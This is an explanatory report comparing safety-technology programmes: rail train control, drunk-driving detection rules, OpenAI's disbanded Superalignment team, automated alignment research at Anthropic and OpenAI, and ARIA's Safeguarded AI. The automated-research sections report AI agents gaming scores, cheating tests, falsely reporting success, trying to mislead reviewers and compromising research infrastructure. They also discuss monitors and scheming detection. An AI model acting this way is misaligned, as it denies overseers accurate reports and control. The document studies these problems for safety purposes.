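Regulators and railways also agreed that some work could wait. Some railways lacked the software to pass trains smoothly from one company's system to another's, so FRA temporarily accepted manual procedures. One railway postponed software that it wanted but did not need for compliance. The federal government provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans to help.

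It is hard to say how much each of these measures contributed. The 2015 deadline was also set by law and backed by fines, but Congress postponed it because enforcing it would have disrupted much of the network. By the end of 2019, more than three-quarters of the railways were in the last two stages before completion. Enforcement in 2020 would have hurt only a few latecomers, so the threat of it was much more credible.

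The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required route miles by 29 December 2020, two days before the deadline. The original law covered about 70,000 miles, but railways could reduce that by sending toxic chemicals along other routes. The law still does not require PTC on about 60% of the American network.

PTC also produced false alarms. During testing, one railway found that it slowed trains that were not speeding. Crews could turn it off to stay on time, but they were due to lose that option at the deadline at the end of 2020. In Spain in 2013, staff had also turned off a malfunctioning control system on a train that later sped, crashed and killed 79 people.

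### Cars that detect a drunk driver

False alarms are a much larger problem for a device in every car. In January 2019 a driver with a blood alcohol level almost four times the legal limit killed five members of the Abbas family, who were driving home to Michigan. Congress named a measure after them and included it in the infrastructure law of 15 November 2021. The measure gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, three years to issue a final rule for new passenger vehicles.

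The rule must require technology that works "passively", which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action by the people in the car. It can judge impairment from how someone drives, measure whether the driver's blood alcohol has reached the legal limit, or do both. If it detects a problem, it must prevent or limit driving. The law leaves the choice of technology to the regulator, and developers are working on three main kinds:

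- **Breath sensors** sample the air near the driver for alcohol. Several states have tested them in official vehicles, but in a version that needs the driver to direct a breath at the sensor.
- **Touch sensors** shine light into a fingertip and estimate blood alcohol from the light that the tissue absorbs.
- **Cameras** follow the driver's eyes and face, and a computer can combine these signs with others, such as swerving. Carmakers already sell camera systems, but most are meant to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness.

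NHTSA began supporting work on the breath and touch sensors in 2008. In its report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), NHTSA said that no vehicle in production could passively measure whether a driver was at or above the legal alcohol limit. Ignition interlocks, which are already in use, require a driver to blow into them before starting the car. They prevent repeat offences among convicted drunk drivers, but they cannot satisfy the law because they are not passive.

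### The missed rule

NHTSA asked the public for information in January 2024 and received more than 3,000 comments, but it missed the November deadline. The law requires it to explain the delay to Congress at least once a year until it issues the rule. It sent explanations in December 2024 and February 2026, and said in the second that its findings had not changed materially.

NHTSA's main reason is accuracy. Sensors still make too many errors in distinguishing drivers just below the legal limit from those just above it. NHTSA also has to write a test that lets a manufacturer know in advance whether a car will pass. It has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but it has no production cars with alcohol sensors in which to study how the vehicle affects the reading. Carmakers have little reason to build such cars before they know what the test will be. The government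 could give NHTSA cars to study by paying for a trial fleet.

Another difficulty is deciding what the car should do when it detects an impaired driver. Refusing to start is fairly safe, but a camera may detect impairment only once the car is moving, and stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash. NHTSA also lists privacy, cybersecurity and public acceptance as unresolved.

These reasons are credible, but NHTSA is often late even with simpler rules. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered the agency to issue 22 rules, and by 2022 it had completed six, all late, according to an advocacy group's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog on Mandated Safety Rules*.

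Opponents have tried to end the mandate, but in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268–164 against removing its funding, The Independent reported in *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. Representative Thomas Massie, who led the attempt, gave the example of a car that classifies a mother as drunk because she swerved to avoid a pet in a snowstorm. Other critics call the device a government "kill switch", although the law does not require remote control. A bill to repeal the mandate was still in committee when CBT News published *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on*.

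The law allows an extension of up to three years, to November 2027. Hughes (2026) explains in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* that this is not a deadline for new cars to have the technology, because manufacturers have no obligation until a final rule takes effect. NHTSA has given no date for a final rule. On 24 October 2026, Blaze Media's opinion column *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026) noted that the agency had not formally proposed a rule, the step before a final one.

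### False alarms and lost lives

The carmakers' trade association warned regulators that if the device gave a false alarm on one trip in 10,000, it could stop thousands of sober drivers every day. That estimate would be right for the first years, when only new cars had the device. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, according to the survey NHTSA uses, or roughly 600 million a day. With the device in every car, the same error rate would produce about 60,000 false alarms a day.

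The calculation also depends on how many drunk drivers the device would stop. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million drunk-driving episodes in 2020, or about 350,000 a day. The figures in the table are for a device that is installed in every car and catches 90% of these episodes.

| False alarms per sober trip | Sober drivers stopped each day | For a driver making 1,000 trips a year | Share of all stops that are mistaken |
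|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 million | 10 times a year | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 600,000 | Once a year | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60,000 | Once in 10 years | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6,000 | Once in 100 years | 2% |

Because drunk trips are rare, a device that correctly cleared 99.9% of sober drivers would still be wrong in two out of three stops. NHTSA warned that 99.9% accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. An error rate of 0.1% across all 227 billion trips would give 227 million errors, so NHTSA may have assumed that only some cars would have the device. It also said it knew of no technology that was claimed to come anywhere close to 99.9% accuracy.

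These stops have to be weighed against the deaths from drunk driving. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver at or above the legal alcohol limit, an average of 34 a day. Rana Abbas Taylor, who lost her sister's family in the 2019 crash, told the Associated Press that when manufacturers ask for more time, supporters hear that more people must die first.

NHTSA's own figures allow a rough comparison between the lives saved and the harm from false alarms. The agency estimates that alcohol helps cause 94% of crashes involving a drunk driver. If that share also holds for deaths, and the device prevented 90% of them, it would save about 10,500 lives a year, or 29 a day. NHTSA values each life saved at $14.1 million, so the benefit would be about $400 million a day. At one false alarm in 10,000, this would exceed the harm unless each mistaken stop cost the driver more than about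 $6,800. The break-even cost would be $680 at one in 1,000 and $68 at one in 100, which is less than many people would lose by missing a day's work.

On these assumptions, the device would benefit the country overall if it gave one false alarm in 10,000, but probably not if it gave one in 100. The carmakers' example is therefore a weak argument against a device with the lower error rate. The calculation leaves out the price of the device, the injuries it would prevent, and drunk drivers who find a way round it. It also treats all mistaken stops alike, although some would strand people in the cold or on the way to a hospital. The errors might not be random, either. If something about a driver's face or medical condition caused false alarms, that person might be unable to start the car week after week.

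Delaying the device by a year would eventually lose about 10,500 lives on the assumptions above, as many as it would save in a full year once nearly all cars had it. The loss is easy to underestimate because only new cars would have the device, so it would save few lives in its first year. But the delay would also reduce the number of lives saved in each later year until nearly all cars had the device. The regulator is to blame for that loss only if a good enough device could have been ready a year earlier. An earlier rule without one would have saved nobody and might have made repeal more likely.

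### Why one law produced results and the other has not

The expected benefits do not explain the difference. The Federal Railroad Administration once estimated that positive train control could have prevented an average of seven deaths a year between 1987 and 1997, while drunk-driving crashes kill about seven people every five hours.

Technical maturity explains part of the difference between the two cases. In 2008 the railways already knew how to stop a train automatically. Most of their remaining work was to make the parts fit together across dozens of companies, which took years and a great deal of money. Developers of car sensors still have to show that the sensors can measure alcohol accurately without the driver's help.

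The laws also put the obligation on different parties. The rail law bound 41 railways directly, and FRA could fine them. The railways paid most of the cost, with federal help, though state and local governments paid much of the commuter railways' share. The car law binds only the regulator. If the regulator issues a rule, carmakers will have to pay for the device and will presumably pass the cost on to buyers. Until then, they can wait without penalty.

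When PTC brakes a train by mistake, the passengers are late, but a trained crew and a dispatcher can deal with the problem. A driver whose car won't start may be alone, and can vote against politicians who support the device. The car device therefore has to meet a stricter standard before the public will accept it, and its opponents have an argument that opponents of PTC never had.

Neither law's first deadline was met, but the two laws handled delay differently. The 2008 law gave FRA no power to extend the deadline, so the railways had to ask Congress, which attached conditions to the extra time. The car law let the transport secretary extend the deadline by up to three years after finding that a rule could not yet meet the legal standards for vehicle safety. This protects drivers from a bad device but does not require progress in exchange for the extension. If November 2027 passes without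 a rule, the provisions quoted in NHTSA's report require only that the agency send Congress another explanation each year.

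## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the plan to have AI do alignment research

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave a new team called Superalignment four years to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The railways finished their automatic brakes under a deadline that only Congress could move, but nobody outside OpenAI could enforce this one. The plan depended on an AI system that could do the research itself, and no such system existed. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months.

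### The plan of July 2023

Alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend. The main method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The method works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who cannot follow a million lines of code written by a model cannot judge whether the code is safe to run, and may reward code that only looks right.

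In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company admitted that existing methods would not work for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level first. With enough computing power ("compute"), it could then scale up that researcher's work and use it to align stronger systems step by step. Aligning the first automated researcher would take three kinds of work:

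1. Train it on tasks that people struggle to judge, with other AI systems helping to evaluate the answers ("scalable oversight"), and study how lessons from tasks people can judge carry over to tasks they cannot ("generalisation").
2. Search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. Train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and confirm that the checks catch them.

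The automated researcher was the plan's critical technology. In 2023 it was at about level 2 on the readiness scale, a concept supported by some promising early experiments, and it was due to be ready by July 2027. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade, so the plan had a margin of two or three years at best.

OpenAI set a high standard for success, which included evidence that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers. Its fallback was a vague hope that the findings would help the company and others "plan appropriately" if the team could not reach a very high level of confidence.

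The plan also had a difficulty that missile defence does not, because an AI that can do alignment research can probably also do the research that makes AI more capable. The AI meant to provide protection could therefore bring the danger closer, whereas an interceptor does not help an enemy build missiles.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. The company promised to devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to the effort over four years.

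### Weak supervisors and strong students

The team had no superhuman AI to experiment on, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI. The team trained the small model on correct answers to a task, which made it a useful but error-prone supervisor. They had it label new examples, then trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to find out how well it could have done.

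The large model might have learned to copy its supervisor's errors. The researchers hoped that its earlier training on text had already given it much of what it needed, so that even flawed labels would show it which task to perform.

They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct answers − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 points, or 60% of the gap. The table gives the results for the three kinds of task.

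| Task | Gap recovered with simple training | Effect of improved methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80% where the models were furthest apart |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some closely matched pairs | Training a chain of models of increasing size helped, especially for the largest students |
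| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training without labels helped, but most of the gap remained |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the weakest results came from the third task, the one closest to how companies align chatbots. The most successful improvement let the student overrule its supervisor. That is useful when the student is more accurate than its supervisor and is trying to give the right answer, but it would be dangerous in a model with aims of its own.

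Burns and colleagues gave two other reasons their experiment might be too easy. Their models had been trained on text written by people, which already included human-level answers, but no such examples would exist for superhuman work. Human errors might also be easier for a future model to imitate than a smaller model's errors were for the models in the experiment.

Later theory supports some of this caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors that depend mainly on the supervisor's quality and the training objective. It also warns against training the student too long on weak labels. The OpenAI team had already seen this problem on the chatbot task, where students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data.

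### The compute that did not arrive

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. The company then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

The following week, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. His sources, half a dozen anonymous people who knew the team's work, said the team drew on the company's ordinary quarterly budget and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra processors between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

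The promise was also unclear. One source said that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. It covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even 20% in each year would have become a smaller share of the company's total as that total grew. If the total had doubled every year, the share would have fallen from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth, when the team expected to be running its automated researchers.

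Leike gave his reasons in public posts, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked him and agreed that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes. They then described an approach that relied more on rigorously testing the models the company was developing.

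Company politics probably made the shortage worse. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss Altman, who returned after the staff rebelled. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after that, though another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever did not come back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share.

### What the closure did and did not test

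OpenAI closed the team less than a quarter of the way through its four years, and nobody had tried to build the automated researcher with the resources OpenAI had promised. As with Brilliant Pebbles, the sponsors gave up before a decisive test, so the closure is poor evidence about whether AI can do alignment research.

The team's history is better evidence about another assumption in the plan, that a company would keep giving large amounts of compute to alignment when it could use the same processors to build products. A team of 25 people could not get its share, and thousands of automated researchers would need far more. Congress had controlled the budget for Brilliant Pebbles, but at OpenAI the managers responsible for honouring the promise of compute also had to supply the competing projects. The promise had no yearly amounts and no outside auditor, so they could let it lapse without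 announcing a decision.

After OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, it still had human feedback and its tests of current models. The company had said that human feedback would not be enough for superintelligence, but no superintelligent system existed yet, so the closure did not put anyone at immediate risk.

After the team was disbanded, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had also worked on the 2023 experiment, took up the idea again at Anthropic, the rival company that develops the Claude models.

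### Experiments with automated researchers

By late 2025 Anthropic was testing whether Claude could choose a better next step than the company's researchers had at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a study in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the weak-to-strong problem, looking for better ways to train a strong model from a weak one's labels. Each copy ran its own experiments, received a score for each attempt and shared its findings on a forum. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. After five days and a combined 800 hours, the agents had recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

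The comparison favors the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the study, that this allowed the agents to fit their methods to the test.

The agents' methods also worked less well on other tasks. The best one, which the agents developed on chatbot conversations, recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second best made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production systems, it gained half a point, which could have been chance.

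Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. One ignored the supervisor and told the strong model to choose the most common answer to a mathematics question, because that answer was usually correct. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and they disqualified the entries.

A second study, in August 2026, covered more of what alignment researchers do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery and making up facts. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for a small model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one processor, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had not seen.

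Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each proposal. The proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising ideas for people to refine, not as a direct comparison. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

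Their last experiment is the closest to the 2023 plan. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

In 2023, using a weaker AI to align a stronger successor was only a proposal. The new result is a step towards doing it, although the conditions were favourable. The two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on one index. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the same audit score that the researchers reported.

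Automated alignment research is now at roughly level 4 or 5 on the readiness scale for problems with a numerical score. It works on these problems in the laboratory and sometimes under more realistic conditions, but the production trial in April failed. It is much less mature for problems without such a score.

### How much research AI now does

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that "leading" is the second-highest level on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation. At that level, an AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached the highest level, full autonomy, in any area Anthropic measured.

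Anthropic based its estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development work on internal messages and documents. It acknowledges that there is no standard method for such estimates and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). The figure covers all AI research and development, so the share for alignment could be higher or lower. It also doesn't measure speed, but in a risk report that August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

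OpenAI has returned to the idea with new dates. In October 2025 Altman called it plausible that the company would have an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met the first target. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

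In more than half of the intern's successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. People also still set the research priorities. The system planned for 2028 would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's new target date for an automated researcher is eight months after the date by which the Superalignment team was supposed to have solved the whole alignment problem. The automated researcher was only the first stage of the 2023 plan, so the full delay is eight months plus however long the remaining stages take. OpenAI also now wants the researcher to advance AI capabilities as well as alignment.

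### Whether capabilities will speed up first

One objection to the plan is based on that wider purpose. A tool that speeds up all AI research brings forward the threat date as well as the readiness date. Suppose that, at the pace of human researchers, dangerous systems are 48 months away and adequate alignment methods are 36 months away. If AI then triples the speed of capabilities research and doubles the speed of alignment research, dangerous systems arrive in 16 months and the alignment methods in 18, which is two months late instead of a year early. With these starting figures, the methods are ready in time only if alignment research speeds up at least three-quarters as much as capabilities research.

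Alignment research may well speed up less than capabilities research. Researchers can usually measure a gain in capability quickly. The agents in the August study could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short, but Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder faults to appear only when an AI has been working for days. Experiments on those faults would be long and expensive. OpenAI also accepts that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities.

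Companies could respond by assigning more of their AI researchers to safety. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that, in a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety, but 12% of the compute for research carried out by AI. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted work as capabilities research when it served safety and capabilities equally. The figures suggest that automation need not favour capabilities, although 88% of the compute for AI-run research still went to capabilities. The Superalignment team's experience is a reason to doubt that a company will protect a larger share for safety when its products need the same processors.

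A company could also slow its capabilities research until alignment catches up, but a partial restriction may only shift the work to other models. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and within a week processor use for reinforcement learning on those models had fallen by 59%. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models.

### Whether anyone can check the work

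In all the successful experiments of 2026, the agents could use a score to check whether an idea had worked, but much of alignment research has no such score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if no AI tries to sabotage the research.

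Their argument concerns the final judgement that a new system is safe. Researchers cannot put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. People often misjudge how much that evidence proves, so they cannot reliably train an AI to make this judgement or check its answers.

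Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and copies of one model are likely to repeat the same mistake.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Ten papers each describe a test that would catch a schemer half the time and never flag an honest system. If the system passes all ten tests and the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a false assumption that would let any system pass, the same results leave a chance of about 9% that the system is scheming, which is more than 90 times as high.

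In most sciences, later experiments would expose the false assumption. In alignment, a company might release the dangerous system before anyone discovered the error.

One reply is that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to devise them. They do not expect that advantage to last if researchers reward agents only for results, because the methods may become too strange for people to follow.

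Anthropic also suggests that agents could find better weak-to-strong methods on problems with a score, and that developers could then use those methods to train AI for problems without one. That would be an advance if it worked, but checking whether it had worked would require a way to judge those harder problems. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing forms of scalable oversight, such as debates between two AIs with a human judge, do not deal well with pieces of evidence that share hidden assumptions.

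Automated researchers could still have a large role despite this objection, because many faults can be measured and much of the work is running experiments. The objection is strongest against letting AI make the final decision about safety.

### Whether the researcher can be trusted

The plan also depends on the first automated researcher not working against its supervisors. In a footnote to its 2023 announcement, OpenAI warned that future models might become able to detect and undermine supervision during training.

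Current models already cheat in simpler ways. When developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time, according to figures collected by Bowkis and colleagues. In the August study, the monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had only resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, though Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

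OpenAI had more serious trouble in July 2026, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down part of its training system and stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls.

Developers can treat the automated researcher as untrusted and monitor what it does. At Anthropic, an automated monitor screens every action that research agents take on its main internal platform. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, and a separate system refers about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. This kind of monitoring is well suited to catching forbidden actions, but it is less likely to catch an agent that takes only permitted actions and reports a plausible, false result.

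Starting with a roughly human-level AI researcher makes this problem easier, because people can still follow most of its work. But under the plan, each system then helps to align a stronger one. If each step had a 95% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, the chance of ten successes in a row would be about 60%, and people would be least able to check the last step.

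## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: funding cancelled because the capability was coming anyway

OpenAI closed the Superalignment team before anyone had built the automated researcher its plan depended on. In November 2025 the British agency ARIA announced that it had cancelled an £18 million award to develop AI abilities that its Safeguarded AI programme needed. It did so because it now expected many of those abilities to be developed without the award.

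Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to fund research at the edge of what is possible. The programme started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

### Proof instead of testing

Developers mostly judge whether an AI system is safe by giving it a set of prompts and counting the dangerous answers, or by asking skilled people to provoke some. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, objected that although a dangerous answer reveals a problem, finding none is weak evidence of how the system would respond to prompts nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every situation the system might plausibly meet. There can be infinitely many of these, so the guarantee has to come from a mathematical argument.

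Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs that provide such guarantees using three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings and how they respond to its actions.
- The safety specification defines the unacceptable outcomes and how unlikely they must be.
- The verifier checks that the AI, acting in the modelled world, meets the specification.

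The specification has to refer to the world because a rule that covers only the AI's inputs and outputs cannot express physical harm. One of Dalrymple's example specifications limits the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

Checking a proof is easy, even when finding it is extremely hard. For example, few people could factor 8,051 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A powerful but untrusted AI can therefore search for the proof, as long as a small, trusted program checks it. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper, because it would let an AI system act only within limits proved to be safe.

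### A worked example: a battery on a small grid

Suppose an AI controls a large battery on a grid that runs at 50 hertz (Hz). Charging the battery lowers the grid's frequency, and discharging raises it. The AI is supposed to make money by charging when electricity is cheap, but customers lose power if the frequency leaves the range from 49.5 to 50.5 Hz.

1. In the world model, the battery can move the frequency by up to 0.15 Hz each second. Unpredictable changes in supply and demand then move it by up to another 0.1 Hz.
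2. The specification requires the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz.
3. The proof concerns a simple rule, that the battery must always bring the frequency to between 49.6 and 50.4 Hz. The unpredictable change cannot then push it out of the permitted range. The battery can always obey the rule, because even at the edge of the range it has to move the frequency by only 0.1 Hz. A grid that starts in the range therefore stays there.

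When the frequency is 49.7 Hz, the AI might propose charging hard enough to lower it to 49.55 Hz. An unlucky change could then take it to 49.45 Hz, so the gatekeeper blocks the action and hands control to a simple backup controller that pushes the frequency towards 50 Hz. If the AI proposes a gentler charge that lowers the frequency to 49.65 Hz, the worst possible result is 49.55 Hz, so the gatekeeper allows the charge. Dalrymple's design included both checks like this during operation and proofs about a whole controller before anyone switched it on.

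Real grids have no firm limit on sudden changes in frequency, because a power station can fail. Suppose that, under the model, the chance of a change larger than 0.1 Hz is one in ten million each second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the chance of leaving the range during a day is at most about 0.9%. Over a year, the same calculation gives an upper limit above 100%, which is useless as a guarantee. The programme therefore aimed for guarantees over limited periods.

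### The abilities ARIA planned to buy

An engineer can do the battery proof by hand, but a national grid has far too many parts for that, and its controller might be a neural network whose workings nobody can read. The programme needed AI to do most of the work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals issued that April, listed four abilities to develop:

| Ability | What the AI would do for a national grid |
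|---|---|
| World modelling | Help engineers turn their knowledge and data into a mathematical model that people can audit |
| Coherent reasoning | Draw consistent conclusions from the model where exact calculation would take too long |
| Safety verification | Show that a proposed action or plan keeps the risk below the limit |
| Policy training | Train a controller that performs well and can be verified, with a safer backup |

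Other teams would build the language for writing models and proofs, and try the result in industries such as energy and health care. In the call, ARIA acknowledged that it did not yet know which approaches to the four abilities would work best. Combined into one system, the abilities were at about level 2 on the readiness scale.

ARIA set aside £1 million for up to five small teams to spend three and a half months planning the work. In June it opened the competition for the main award with a second call, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025). One organisation would receive the whole £18 million and work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

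ARIA set strict conditions and warned applicants that it might fund nobody. The winner had to be a British non-profit with excellent computer security, a board devoted to the public interest and at least £3.6 million from other funders. Companies and universities could take part only by setting up a separate non-profit. ARIA was worried about misuse, because a method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also work for a harmful one.

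### The decision to stop

Dalrymple explained the cancellation in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous 12 months, every leading AI model had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI can complete, had also exceeded expectations. Dalrymple now expected many of the abilities to "come online soon by default", which made a dedicated team much less valuable.

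Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant for the main award. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that ARIA could do this so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

Stopping then was cheap, because ARIA had committed at most £1 million to the planning grants. It also spared the winner two years of work on abilities that a new commercial model might match within months.

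ARIA published too little evidence for such a specific forecast. METR's measurements cover software tasks, which are closer to writing proofs than to modelling a power grid. The application form asked each team to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do for each of the four abilities, and to predict the effect of its own work while allowing for general progress in AI. The answers would have been better evidence, but Dalrymple doesn't mention them in the interview, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them influenced the decision.

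Cancelling the award also removed its conditions. AI companies may supply the same abilities, but they have no obligation to ARIA to have a public-interest board or to keep dangerous methods secure.

### The agreement that became less likely

A gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems that operate behind it. Dalrymple had therefore hoped that countries would agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with proven limits. In his simplified model of their rivalry, countries expected this route to take 30 years and yield 3% of the profit from unrestricted AI, so none would want such an agreement. If a successful programme changed those expectations to 13 years and 6%, cooperation would become rational. These figures were assumptions, but they illustrate ARIA's aim for the demonstrations, which was to persuade governments and companies that the safer route was fast and profitable enough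 to accept.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, revised the plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann repeats that AI had advanced faster than expected and adds that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page gives a related reason for changing the applications, which is that the programme had assumed the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, and ARIA now considers this false. A gatekeeper on the grid's own controller would not stop a hacker from attacking the grid with an AI that has no gatekeeper.

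The expected progress in AI explains why ARIA cancelled the award, but the fading prospect of an agreement does more to explain why it gave up the larger aim. If faster AI progress had been the only change, ARIA could have waited for the abilities it needed and built the gatekeeper sooner. Without an agreement, though, even a working gatekeeper would protect only those who chose to use it.

### Where the money went

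ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's tools, which were only one part of the original design. The teams are building a common language for models, specifications and proofs, and a database in which many AI agents can work on proofs at once. They are also designing ways for people to check the agents' assumptions.

The winner of the award was supposed to approve the tools' requirements in May 2026 and take over maintaining the code in 2027, so dropping the award left this work unassigned. Ammann lists long-term maintenance among the programme's open questions.

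ARIA also dropped its planned second round of applications in physical industries. Existing projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, could run to their scheduled end, but the new applications are mainly in cybersecurity. By December 2026 ARIA was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its most important properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system.

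Cybersecurity is a less ambitious goal than safeguarding advanced AI but has a better record. In the earlier HACMS programme, the American defence research agency DARPA put formally verified software into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. The main obstacle to wider use was the labour of writing proofs. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use. It would protect a grid from some attacks by AI-assisted hackers, but not from a bad decision by the grid's own controller.

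### Whether the abilities arrived

Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets a specification, has provided the best evidence for ARIA's forecast. It suits AI because errors in a proof do little harm. As Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction*, if a model writes nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

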